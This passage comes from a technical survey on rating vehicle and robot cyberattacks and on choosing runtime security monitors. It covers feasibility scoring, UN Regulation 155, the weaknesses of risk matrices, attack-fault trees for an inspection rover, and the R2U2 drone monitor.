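Assessors add up the points. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. They also grade the consequence for road users in terms of safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy. An example matrix in the standard then gives a risk score from 1 to 5:

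| Consequence | Feasibility very low | Feasibility low | Feasibility medium | Feasibility high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Major** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Moderate** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Negligible** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The feasibility rating leaves out motive. NIST's method begins with the chance that an adversary will try an attack, but none of the five feasibility factors covers this. An easy attack that nobody has a reason to carry out therefore gets the same rating as an equally easy one that thieves could profit from.

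### One attack with four ratings

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, scored an attack on the check that a control unit makes before it runs its software. The attacker fires an electromagnetic pulse at the chip at the right moment, which can disrupt the check and let the unit accept tampered software. The first person to attack this kind of unit might need up to six months, expert skills and specialized equipment, but only public information. With a unit of their own to practise on, they have unlimited opportunity. The total is

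17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 27,

so feasibility is very low. Once someone publishes the method, another expert might repeat it within a week, and the total drops to 1 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 11, which is high. Breier and Hou also scored attackers who know the published method but have less access to the car:

| Attacker | Points | Feasibility | Risk score if the consequence is major |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, with their own unit | 27 | Very low | 1 |
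| Follower, with their own unit | 11 | High | 4 |
| Follower, working in a repair shop | 15 | Medium | 3 |
| Follower, with brief access to someone else's car | 21 | Low | 2 |

The chip and its defences are the same in every row. The scale also jumps sharply at one month. If the assessors expect the first attacker to need five weeks instead of four, the total rises from 14 to 27 and feasibility drops from medium to very low.

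Because cars can stay in service for well over a decade, Breier and Hou recommend rating an attack by how easily a follower could repeat it, unless evidence shows that the attack must be worked out again for each unit. They also don't count resistance to an attack without suitable evidence. This is prudent, but it makes the ranking less selective. All four hardware attacks they compared rate high for a follower who has their own unit, including one that requires only a standard programming tool.

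The standard's two other methods have the opposite fault. One looks only at how the attacker reaches the target, and it rates every attack that needs physical access as very low. The other borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software weaknesses. It multiplies a constant by values for access, complexity, required privileges and user involvement. For physical access, the highest possible result is

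8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91,

and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. An unprotected port that exposes the key to a whole fleet gets the same rating as a key inside a hardened chip.

Many attacks take several steps, and analysts disagree about how to combine the steps' scores. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) scores the whole path by its hardest step, whereas *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) adds the scores together. A path with two 11-point steps scores 11 under the first rule, which means high feasibility, and 22 under the second, which means low feasibility.

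When several paths lead to the same harm, the easiest one usually sets the rating. *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Xie and Wang, 2026) describes how an attacker can tamper with a controller's software either through the diagnostic socket or by breaking into the entertainment system through its USB port and continuing from there. Even if the socket route were the easiest and set the rating, a monitor on the socket would miss an attack through the USB port.

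### What UN Regulation 155 requires

Carmakers have a legal reason to monitor as well. In countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), written by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, a maker needs cybersecurity approval for each type of vehicle. The maker must:

- equip the vehicles to detect and prevent attacks, and to supply data for investigating them;
- monitor continually for attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, including on cars already on the road;
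- be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers;
- report the results to the authorities at least once a year.

If the reporting or response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the maker's security management system.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that every maker must consider. Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 attack vectors in the annex, including false cooperative awareness messages, floods of traffic on the car's internal network and the deletion of event logs. The regulation sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate, and it lets makers choose where to monitor.

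The maker's ranking also affects the official tests. Authorities check the detection measures through documents, then test a sample of the security measures, focusing on risks that the maker rated high. If the maker rates a threat too low, the vehicle may have no monitor for it, and the authorities may not run the test that could have revealed the mistake.

### Fifty-two attacks, of which 37 were significant

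Starting from attacks that people have already carried out makes a ranking less speculative. *Resilient Shield* (Strandberg, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2021), a study from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, collected 52 attacks on vehicles from ten years of research papers, vulnerability databases and news reports.

They graded each attack from 1 to 3 on where and when someone could carry it out, what expertise it required and how long it took, and used the highest grade as its probability. They graded its operational, safety, privacy and financial effects on the same scale and used the highest grade as its consequence. They multiplied the two and called an attack significant if the product was 6 or 9. Of the 52 attacks, 37 (71%) qualified.

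The method partly explains the high share. An attack that requires rare expertise still gets the top probability grade if it is quick. If someone filled in all seven grades at random, the highest of the three probability grades would be a 3 in 19 of 27 cases, and the highest of the four consequence grades would be a 3 in 65 of 81. About 90% of the attacks would then count as significant. The choice of attacks probably raised the share too, since researchers and journalists have little reason to publicize harmless ones.

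A ranking that rates 37 of 52 attacks (71%) as significant is of little use for choosing monitors. Suppose a carmaker can run only ten monitors, each for one attack. Choosing at random from all 52 attacks would give each a 19% chance of being monitored, and choosing at random from the 37 significant ones would give each of those a 27% chance. The significant attacks could be split further by score, but only into two groups, the 9s and the 6s.

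Strandberg and colleagues had the broader aim of finding defences for a whole vehicle. They matched the attacked parts of the car with 22 kinds of defence, such as message authentication, secure start-up and anomaly detection. A long list of attacks is less of a problem here, because one defence can stop many of them. They left testing the defences for later.

Their search found no clear case of repudiation, such as deleting records to hide an attack, but they expected these attacks to become more frequent. An attack is less likely to end up in a database of known attacks if the attacker erases the evidence, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that the threat is rare. The UN annex includes log deletion, so a maker has to consider it anyway.

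### Where to put the monitors

Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues at Hitachi extended threat analysis to find places in the car where a monitor could detect an attack. They start with a threat and draw a fault tree of the events that could cause it. They then describe the attacker's actions in more detail using the cyber kill chain, Lockheed Martin's seven-step description of an intrusion, and group the steps into four phases. The preparation phase happens outside the vehicle, where a monitor in the car can't detect it. The other three cover the attacker's actions from entering the car to reaching the target, and each place where one of these actions could be visible becomes a candidate monitoring point.

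They picture the target at the centre of a castle, with rings of defence around it and attack paths running inwards. The rings have numbers that rise towards the outside and represent the time an attacker still needs to reach the target. Kayashima and colleagues compare sets of monitoring points by three measures:

- **Promptness** is the average, over all entry points, of the outermost ring with a monitor on that path: (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n.
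- **Coverage** is the percentage of attack paths with at least one monitor.
- **Risk reduction** gives each entry point a slice of the circle in proportion to the highest risk on its path. Multiplying the slice by the ring number shows how valuable an early alarm on that path would be.

Here is an invented example for a navigation system. An attacker can enter through the mobile network (risk 4, outermost monitor in ring 4), Bluetooth (risk 3, ring 3) or USB (risk 1, ring 2). A single monitor beside the navigation system, in ring 1, covers all three paths. The last column adds up each path's share of the risk multiplied by its ring number:

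| Placement | Monitors | Promptness | Coverage | Risk-weighted promptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost point on every path | 3 | 3.0 | 100% | 3.4 |
| Outermost points, but none for USB | 2 | 2.3 | 67% | 3.1 |
| Beside the navigation system | 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |

Kayashima and colleagues found the same pattern in their example, also a navigation system in a fictitious car. Monitors at the outermost points gave the best promptness and risk reduction. Leaving out two entry points made all three measures worse, but promptness and risk reduction were still better than with monitors next to the target.

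The outermost points have an advantage because promptness is defined to rise with the ring number. The measures don't include a monitor's chance of detecting an attack, and outer monitors mostly watch for precursors, which are weaker evidence of one. Suppose the three outer monitors each catch 30% of attacks and the inner one catches 90%. If the car can respond in the time left at ring 1, the inner monitor prevents three times as much harm with a third of the monitors.

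The method is still useful for listing candidates, which a risk score alone doesn't do. A designer could then estimate the chance of detection, the false alarms and the cost for each candidate. Kayashima and colleagues list cost and ease of maintenance as future work.

### Choosing which events leave the car

A carmaker also has to decide what each monitor reports, and to whom. Many makers run a vehicle security operations centre, where analysts examine reports from the whole fleet. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025) works through this choice for Unified Diagnostic Services, the protocol that workshops use to read faults and load software. It divides the work between three places:

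- sensors in the car log diagnostic events together with their context, using standard security events from the industry group AUTOSAR where these exist;
- the operations centre processes the logs and checks alerts;
- threat intelligence staff look for outside news that should trigger a review, such as a newly published attack.

The paper's assessment is qualitative, and tests on real vehicles are still to come.

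Published attacks support monitoring diagnostics. Breier and Hou examined ten attacks on vehicle components and found that seven involved a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function. Only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. The sample is small, but it suggests that events such as diagnostic logins and software updates should be among the first to be monitored.

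Carmakers need outside news of attacks because some attacks never touch a customer's car. A criminal can buy a spare control unit, measure its power use in a laboratory and work out a secret key that every car of that model shares. Monitors in customers' cars cannot detect this. The maker may learn of the attack from a publication, or when someone uses the stolen key. Breier and Hou treat a published attack on a similar component as a reason to reassess the rating.

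*A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) identifies computing power, memory and communication as the main constraints on what a car can detect by itself. Sending everything to the operations centre would shift the workload to its staff. If each of a million cars sends one false alarm a month, the centre receives about 33,000 a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take almost 350 people working eight-hour shifts.

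The centre may also be unreachable or too slow. Hamad and Steinhorst note that an attack can cut a car's connection to it, and that resolving an incident sometimes takes days or weeks. They argue that cars should respond to urgent attacks themselves and share some of the information with the centre. The car also has information about its current situation, which ratings from the design stage usually leave out. A false position signal is much more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park, so the car could respond immediately on the motorway but only log the event in the car park.

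### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Cox (2008) analyzed these tables mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. A table can give very different risks the same grade, or grade a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

The 3×3 matrix that Farrell and colleagues used for vehicle messages can produce such a reversal. Suppose likelihood and consequence both run from 0 to 1, and each scale is cut into thirds for low, medium and high:

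| Threat | Likelihood | Consequence | Product | Grade in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 (medium) | 0.67 (high) | 0.23 | High |
| B | 0.33 (low) | 0.99 (high) | 0.33 | Medium |
| C | 0.66 (medium) | 0.66 (medium) | 0.44 | Medium |

Threat B has over 40% more expected harm than threat A but ranks below it because B's likelihood falls just under a boundary. Threat C has almost twice as much expected harm as A and also ranks below it. A team that monitored only high-rated threats would choose A, which has the least expected harm of the three.

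Matrices are also especially unreliable for comparing threats A and B because the more likely threat does less harm. Cox showed that when this pattern holds across a set of risks, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The pattern is plausible for cars, since thefts are common and remote takeovers of moving vehicles are rare.

Cox also argued that the grades can't show how best to divide money between countermeasures. Two threats with the same grade may differ greatly in how much risk a given sum would remove.

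### Attackers who respond to defences

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected to treating an attack like an equipment failure with a fixed probability. More precise numbers would not solve this problem, because attackers gather information and compare their options before they act. Even a careful, well-calibrated expert can misjudge the probability of an attack when the attacker knows different things. Attackers can also learn about defences, so protecting one target may make another more attractive.

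Rating effort avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require predicting what attackers will choose. But the rating has to be redone when the defences change. In Breier and Hou's scores for a follower with their own unit, reading a secret through an open debugging port takes 3 points, and recovering a key by measuring power use takes 8. If both methods yield the same key, the rating is based on the port, the easier path, and is high. Closing the port leaves power measurement as the easiest path, and the rating is still high. Breier and Hou therefore have assessors fix the easier path and then evaluate the harder one again.

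A monitor on the debugging port may lead an attacker to measure power use instead, so the designer should count only the harm that the monitor still prevents after the switch. Some planners of industrial defences go further and assume that the attacker will see every defence and choose the best remaining target.

### How well expert raters agree

A ranking also depends on who assigns the scores. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics* (2025) compares a vehicle security group's vulnerability scores with NIST's own. Each vulnerability receives eight values, which describe factors such as how an attacker reaches the system and how badly the attack damages its availability. The raters agreed on 279 of 320 values, or 87.2%.

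Agreement on 87.2% of individual values is good, but if disagreements were independent, the chance of agreeing on all eight values for a vulnerability would be 0.872⁸, or about a third. Disagreements may cluster on difficult cases, which would make complete agreement more common. Some are large, as with one vulnerability where the group saw no effect on availability and NIST rated the effect high. The percentage also isn't corrected for chance agreement.

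These values describe software weaknesses, and agreement on the five feasibility factors could well be lower because assessors often have to imagine the attack. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) reports feedback from practitioners who used an earlier rating method with similar factors. Unclear guidance had led to long discussions and to groups interpreting the same factor differently. "Window of opportunity" was one of the most troublesome factors, because it mixes how close an attacker must get with how long they have. The paper proposes grading the two separately. Breier and Hou cite later industry criticism of the same factor.

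Written definitions may not be enough to fix this. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, describes research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people understood verbal descriptions very differently even with guidelines. It also cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. When raters use so little of the scale, they can agree often without distinguishing the threats well.

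### The case for using a matrix anyway

Supporters of risk matrices accept much of this criticism. Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, grants that matrices can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. But he objects that Cox's paper tests matrices with poorly defined categories. He considers the paper's only table of consequences a poor example and says it groups probabilities instead of describing likelihood levels properly.

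Better definitions would help raters agree, and inconsistent colouring is avoidable. An article in JPT, an oil industry magazine, found that most of the papers it examined had matrices in which some red cells were less risky than yellow ones. But the reversal between threats A and B would remain even if every rater agreed, because it comes from dividing a continuous scale into three levels.

A stronger argument is that matrices are quick. A carmaker has to consider dozens of threats for each type of vehicle, often before anyone has data on them, and engineers from different departments can fill in a matrix together in a meeting. Lautenbach and colleagues report that practitioners wasted effort by fully analysing threats that turned out to be minor. They suggest first grading each threat only by its consequence and whether the attack works remotely. This saves time, but it gives every physical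 attack a low initial grade, so someone should check any that could expose a secret shared by a whole fleet.

Cox recommended using matrices with caution and clearly explaining the judgements behind the grades. A matrix is good enough for deciding which threats to analyse first, as Farrell and colleagues argued for theirs. To choose between monitors, the team needs estimates of detection, false alarms and cost, which it can compare directly without turning them back into grades.

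## An inspection rover: turning an attack tree into monitors

A rover that inspects a nuclear facility can suffer radiation damage because of a fault or because someone has tampered with its orders. In *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification*, Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher (2022) put both causes in one tree, removed the branches they did not want to monitor, and turned the rest into monitors for a simulated rover. They chose the branches by judgement, without the risk scores that helped select threats to vehicle messages. The monitors gave the intended verdicts on the published examples, but the tree's structure leaves some serious gaps.

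### Attack trees, fault trees and their gates

An attack-fault tree combines an attack tree, like the one Farrell and colleagues drew for spoofed collisions, with a fault tree. A fault tree starts with an accident and branches into the failures that could cause it.

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that crashes into a person. A damaged rotor or a loss of control can cause the crash. The drone loses control if it miscalculates its path or if messages to it get lost. An attacker can make messages get lost by finding out which components receive them and then flooding those components. The rotor damage and the miscalculation are faults, and the attacker's two actions are attack steps.

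Gates connect the events in the tree. Cardoso and colleagues use four kinds, shown here for three events a, b and c:

| Gate | When it triggers | Sequences that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| OR | At least one event occurs | a; b; c |
| AND | All events occur, in any order | abc; acb; bac; bca; cab; cba |
| Sequential AND | All events occur in the given order | abc |
| Voting, 2 of 3 | At least two events occur | ab; ac; ba; bc; ca; cb |

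The last column makes a tree useful for monitoring. *Bridging Threat Models and Detections* (2025) defines the meaning of an attack tree as the set of event sequences that complete the attack, and a monitor can check whether a trace matches one of these sequences.

Writing out every sequence soon becomes impractical. A voting gate that needs k events out of n has n! ÷ (n − k)! minimal sequences, which is 6 for two out of three but 30,240 for five out of ten. Cardoso and colleagues instead nest the conditions, so if a occurs first, the monitor waits for b or c.

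### Six steps from tree to monitor

The method has six steps:

1. Draw an attack-fault tree for the system.
2. Develop the system until a prototype or simulation runs.
3. Prune the tree until it contains only what the developers want to detect at runtime.
4. Give each remaining node, except the top one, a runtime event that shows when it has occurred.
5. Follow each branch and combine its events into a property.
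6. Generate monitors from the properties.

People prune the tree and assign the events, using logs or their knowledge of the system. Extracting the properties is partly automatic, and software generates the monitors.

Cardoso and colleagues give three reasons for pruning a branch in step 3. It may be obsolete, because trees drawn early in a project are broad and some concerns lose their importance once the system exists. Developers may already have verified it by another method, such as checking a model of the system. Or its monitor may use too much computing power, so developers have to keep only the most important monitors.

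An attack on a radio link is safe to prune if the final design no longer has that link. Pruning a concern that has only become less important is harder to justify because it relies on a judgement about likelihood or consequence, even if nobody writes down a score.

Verification justifies pruning only while its assumptions hold, and an attacker may be able to break them. In the research preview *From Attack Tree to Model Checker*, Hussain, Dennis and colleagues (2026) describe a way to make these assumptions explicit. They match each leaf of an attack tree to a pattern in the CAPEC catalogue and write the pattern as a logical rule that the attack has its effect if the attacker's prerequisites hold. They then check the effect against a model of the robot with and without a countermeasure. With this record, developers would know which control allowed them to prune a branch, and could restore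 the branch if someone later removed the control.

### What the rover's tree left out

The rover is a simulated four-wheeled Jackal controlled by a software agent. It drives to a series of waypoints, where it measures radiation and uses a camera to look for leaking barrels and pipes. If a reading reaches 250, a limit chosen for the demonstration, the rover should stop what it is doing and drive to the entrance for decontamination.

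The top event is radiation damage to the rover. In outline, the tree looks like this:

- The rover is moving to an inspection waypoint OR is already there. In either case, it takes images AND a radiation reading.
  - Images: at least two of three camera faults occur. *(pruned)*
  - Radiation: a new reading arrives, THEN its value is high, THEN the rover receives a command to move somewhere other than the entrance. One of these also happens:
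    - the battery runs out; *(pruned)*
    - the rover stays in the contaminated area for over 10 seconds;
    - an attacker alters the waypoint on its way to the route planner.

Cardoso and colleagues pruned the camera branch because they assumed that other methods had verified the camera. On a real rover, someone would have to do that verification, since the camera may reveal a leak beyond the radiation sensor's range. They pruned the battery branch because the simulation had no battery model, which doesn't quite fit any of the three reasons. A real rover with a flat battery could be stranded next to the source.

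The effect of pruning a branch also depends on the gate it belongs to. If the battery branch is removed from its OR gate, the monitor detects one fewer problem. Removing the camera branch makes the monitor more prone to alarms, because that branch belongs to an AND gate and high radiation can now lead to an alarm without any camera faults.

They pruned only faults and kept the one kind of attack in the tree, the altered waypoint. The experiment therefore shows how to prune a tree but doesn't test whether developers can choose well between threats.

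### Ten events and four properties

The rover runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which programs exchange messages over named channels. The monitors read four of these channels. Six of the ten runtime events are messages, and the other four are conditions on the values in them:

| Event | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command to move to a waypoint | Command channel |
| 2 | Report that the rover has reached the waypoint | Movement results |
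| 3 | Command to inspect the waypoint | Command channel |
| 4 | Radiation reading at time T1 | Radiation sensor |
| 5 | The reading is at least 250 | Condition on event 4 |
| 6 | Command to move to a new waypoint at time T2 | Command channel |
| 7 | The new waypoint is not the entrance | Condition on event 6 |
| 8 | T2 ≥ T1 + 10 seconds | Condition on events 4 and 6 |
| 9 | The route planner receives a goal | Planner goals |
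| 10 | The goal differs from the new waypoint | Condition on events 6 and 9 |

The pruned tree has four branches, and each gives one property:

| Property | Cause | Where the rover is | Events in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | Fault | Moving to a waypoint | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| φ₂ | Fault | At a waypoint | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| φ₃ | Attack | Moving to a waypoint | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
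| φ₄ | Attack | At a waypoint | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 |

Cardoso and colleagues tested the four properties separately and merged them into one. The properties describe bad behaviour, so the verdicts mean the opposite of those from the delivery robot's login monitor. "Satisfied" is the alarm, and "violated" means the trace does not match the fault or attack.

### A reading of 257

One published trace matches φ₁:

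| Time in seconds | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | Command to move to waypoint 0 | Not yet known |
| 15.6 | Command to inspect waypoint 0 | Not yet known |
| 16.1 | Radiation reading of 257 | Not yet known |
| 30.241 | Command to move to waypoint 1 | Satisfied |

The reading is above the limit of 250, and the next move command comes 14.141 seconds later (30.241 − 16.1), above the limit of 10 seconds, so the monitor reports a fault. In a second trace, the move command comes 1.4 seconds after the reading, and the verdict is "violated", so there is no alarm.

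The first alarm is about four seconds late. The rover exceeded its limit at 26.1 seconds, but the monitor compares the times only when a move command arrives. If the rover is stuck and no command comes, the verdict remains "not yet known" while radiation damages the rover. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge that their trees do not represent time explicitly, and leave gates with time intervals to future work. A timer started at the high reading could raise the alarm after 10 seconds, whether or not a command arrived.

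The second trace is more serious than its verdict suggests. After the reading of 257, the rover goes to another inspection waypoint, although its rules require it to go to the entrance. The property has no branch for a rover that leaves promptly for the wrong destination. It also misses a rover that stays for an hour and then heads for the entrance, because event 7 requires a destination other than the entrance.

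### The altered waypoint

The attack properties compare the waypoint in the command with the goal that the planner receives, but only after a high radiation reading. The same tampering in a clean corridor therefore raises no alarm. An attacker could use such tampering to send the rover into a contaminated room.

This follows from choosing radiation damage as the top event. Cardoso and colleagues note that other trees could cover collisions and other undesired events, and that the same attack could appear in several of them. A simpler solution is to add a separate property requiring every goal the planner receives to match the latest move command. This property uses two channels the monitor already reads, and it applies everywhere, though designers would have to check that no legitimate program changes the goal.

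Event 7 also prevents the attack properties, as written, from matching the attack that Cardoso and colleagues describe, which changes the decontamination waypoint to something else. The properties require event 7 to be true, but it is false when the agent orders the rover to the entrance and an attacker changes the goal. The published monitor code drops this requirement for the attack, but it also treats the new move command and the planner's goal as alternatives. The two published attack traces accordingly contain no second move command to compare with the goal, so they don't show that the monitor can detect a mismatch.

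As with the overloaded cars, an alarm doesn't show what caused it, whatever its label in the tree. A software error could change a waypoint, and an attacker could keep the rover in the radiation for too long by blocking its commands. Researchers have used Bayesian methods to distinguish such causes on drones.

### How much the monitors slowed the rover

Cardoso and colleagues measured the monitors' overhead by running missions with and without them, varying the number of waypoints. The monitors added almost no mission time, and the overhead stayed nearly constant as the missions got longer. The researchers expect similar results in larger systems because the monitors run outside the rover's software and only read its messages.

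That is plausible for a few monitors, but the test covered only one simulated robot and the properties from one small attack tree. It ran on a four-core laptop processor with 16 GB of memory, and many robots have much less. The overhead was negligible, so it was no reason to prune anything here. The test also doesn't show how many monitors a rover could run before overhead made pruning necessary.

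### Pruning with numbers

Cardoso and colleagues suggest that future users could analyse the tree statistically and prune the less likely or less dangerous branches. The method they have in mind comes from *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017), which introduced attack-fault trees. Kumar and Stoelinga add numbers such as probability, cost and damage to the leaves, then compute the most likely attack path, the costliest failure or the expected damage, if necessary within a time limit or an attacker's budget. They then use a sensitivity analysis to find the attack step that affects the result most.

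The drone tree shows the basic calculation. Pekaric and colleagues give example probabilities of 0.7 for rotor damage, 0.2 for a miscalculation, 0.1 for finding the right components and 0.8 for flooding them. If the events are independent:

- flooding succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08;
- the drone loses control with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.92) = 0.264;
- it crashes into someone with probability 1 − (0.3 × 0.736) ≈ 0.78.

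Removing the flooding branch lowers the last figure only to 0.76, while removing the rotor branch lowers it to 0.264. A designer who pruned branches by their contribution to the crash probability would therefore remove flooding first.

*An Attack-Fault Tree Analysis of a Movable Railroad Bridge* (Jablonski, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied Kumar and Stoelinga's method to a bridge that swings aside for ships. The researchers gave each attack step a cost, a duration, an amount of damage and a chance of detection, then simulated attackers with different skills and budgets. A state attacker with $10 million and no risk of detection succeeded within ten years in 34.1% of runs. The researchers then disabled nine attacks one at a time. Disabling the attack that cuts the bridge's network links lowered the success rate to 27.5%, while disabling any one of the others left it between 33.0% and 35.8%.

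A designer could use this to decide which branches to keep, but the small differences are probably noise. An earlier simulation of the same attacker gave 36.0% from 371 runs, which implies a margin of error of about five percentage points. Even the result for cutting the links is not certain if it came from a similar number of runs. An attack can also appear unimportant only because other attacks achieve the same thing, so pruning several such branches together may drop a serious threat from the tree.

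The same model can estimate how much detection reduces an attacker's chance of success. With the detection chances that Jablonski and colleagues assumed, the state attacker's chance fell from 36.0% to 22.6%, and a hacker with half the budget fell from 12.7% to 4.5%. These estimates are more useful for choosing monitors than likelihood and damage alone. The researchers caution that the tree ignores the state of the bridge, although many faults can happen only while it is moving.

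For a new rover, most of these numbers would be guesses. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019) offers a partial solution, which is to leave times and costs as unknowns and calculate which values would make an attack possible. Developers could then prune a branch if the attack required an implausibly large budget.

Later work has made the analysis faster and more automatic. In *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024) objects that simulation models like Kumar and Stoelinga's become too large for big trees, and that it is hard to tell what their results measure. His method calculates an attacker's best chance of success at each level of spending. In his example, an attacker needs to disable one of a system's two components. Each fails only if a random fault, with probability 0.5, coincides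 with an attack that costs 10. An attacker who must act before seeing any faults has to spend 20 for a 75% chance of success, while one who can see the faults first needs to spend at most 10 for the same chance. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends on what the attacker can observe, and someone who could read the rover's radiation sensor would know when to tamper with its route.

Pekaric and colleagues built a tool that generates much of the tree from a running ROS drone. It identifies the drone's software, looks up known vulnerabilities and attaches them to fault trees that safety experts have drawn. For likelihood, it uses a public estimate p of the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability. It assumes that the chance reaches p after 30 days, which gives a daily rate of

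λ = −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30.

If p is 0.1, the rate is about 0.0035 a day, or one successful attack in 285 days on average. In a test on a drone system with 21 ROS programs, the tool found 77 relevant vulnerabilities, and a fault tree of 33 nodes grew to 1,845. A full run took about 15 minutes. The tool gives the drone's control software an estimate of the mean time to failure, which the software can use when deciding whether to reconfigure itself. It doesn't prune the tree or choose monitors, and pruning a tree of that size by hand would be slow.

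Pekaric and colleagues advise using only changes in this estimate, because the absolute values are too uncertain. One of seven experts at a workshop was sceptical of relying on the calculated figures at all, since many successful attacks go unrecorded. Altering the rover's waypoint could be one such attack. Unless it exploited a catalogued vulnerability, an engineer would have to add the attack and its probability by hand.

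## A drone: watching for attacks and for their effects

The rover's monitors could not distinguish a waypoint altered by an attacker from one altered by a software error. R2U2, a monitoring unit that has run on NASA drones, is designed to separate such causes. It checks for suspicious inputs, such as a dangerous radio command, and for abnormal behaviour that follows them. A Bayesian network, which calculates the probabilities of hidden causes from observed events, then combines this evidence to estimate how likely an attack is.

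R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) was originally designed to detect hardware failures. Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier extended it to security threats in *R2U2* (2015), using the DragonEye, a small NASA aircraft with a wingspan of 1.1 metres. Moosbrugger, Rozier and Schumann expanded this work in a 2017 paper, also titled *R2U2*. R2U2 detected all three simulated attacks, but the researchers published results from only one flight per attack, and most of the probabilities in its Bayesian network were guesses.

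### Which attacks they chose to monitor

The researchers list four ways to attack a drone: through its radio link, by jamming or spoofing its sensors, through its software, and physically, for example by catching it in a net. They chose to monitor the first three. They assumed that every attack arrives by radio while the drone is flying, and didn't rate the threats by likelihood or consequence.

Some evidence supported this assumption. The DragonEye's open-source flight software does not encrypt commands by default, and the researchers note that many drones' computers are too weak for encryption. In 2011, Iran allegedly captured a CIA drone by jamming its command link and sending it false GPS signals.

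The assumption also excludes some attacks. Schumann and colleagues leave out attackers who deceive the compass with a strong magnet, and both papers leave out attacks through already compromised flight software. R2U2 therefore covers software only partly. It can watch for signs such as memory leaks, but none of the three experiments tested this. It also receives its data from the flight software, so a compromised program could feed it false readings. If the program only crashed, R2U2 could at least detect that the data had stopped or arrived late.

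Within these limits, the researchers chose four kinds of suspicious input and four kinds of abnormal behaviour. All eight can have innocent causes:

| Sign | Kind | Possible attack | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed or illegal commands | Input | Flooding the link | Transmission errors |
| Dangerous commands, such as a reset in the air | Input | Crashing the drone | A mistake or a necessary adjustment |
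| Repeated or nonsensical waypoints | Input | Hijacking | A change of mission |
| Sudden changes in GPS signals | Input | Jamming or spoofing | Poor reception |
| Oscillation | Effect | Malicious control settings | Turbulence |
| Departure from the flight path | Effect | Hijacking or spoofing | An unplanned manoeuvre |
| Jumping or drifting sensor readings | Effect | Spoofing | A failing sensor |
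| Memory leaks or missed deadlines | Effect | Exploited software | A programming error |

### From raw signals to a probability

A low-priority task on the flight computer sends readings five times a second to a separate board the size of a credit card. The monitoring calculations run on this board, so they can't delay the flight controls. The data then pass through three layers.

The first layer filters the signals. It can average out noise, measure how strongly the aircraft oscillates at different frequencies, and compare the results with thresholds. This produces true-or-false statements, such as "the nose is oscillating".

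The second layer checks these statements against temporal-logic formulas. It runs on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, which an attacker can't reprogram in flight. Each formula has two observers. One reports "true", "false" or "maybe" at every time step. The other waits until the verdict is certain, then reports it along with the time step it applies to. For example, if a condition must hold from two to six steps after step 0, the first observer still reports "maybe" at step 5, and the second can report "true for step 0" at step 6.

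The third layer is the Bayesian network. It consists of variables, such as "the drone is under attack" and "the radio link is healthy", and tables that give the probability of each warning under each combination of causes. The network takes the observers' verdicts as evidence and outputs updated probabilities. It has no memory, because the temporal formulas handle everything to do with time.

### A dangerous command and an oscillating aircraft

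The DragonEye receives commands through MAVLink, a common protocol for messages between drones and ground stations. An operator can use MAVLink to adjust gains, the numbers that set how strongly the flight software corrects an error. If a gain is far too high, the aircraft overcorrects, oscillates and may eventually break apart.

One formula for suspicious inputs says that nobody may send a dangerous command between takeoff and landing:

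□(takeoff → (¬dangerous U landed))

As before, □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The arrow means "if, then". "Dangerous" covers a group of commands, including those that reset the flight software and recalibrate the sensors.

An abnormal flight response can be written as

□[0,300] O

where O means that the aircraft is oscillating, and the brackets limit "always" to the next 300 time steps. Each step lasts 0.2 seconds, so the oscillation must continue for a minute.

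To connect an input with its effect, Schumann and colleagues used a formula whose core is

C ∧ ♦[0,1200] □[0,300] O.

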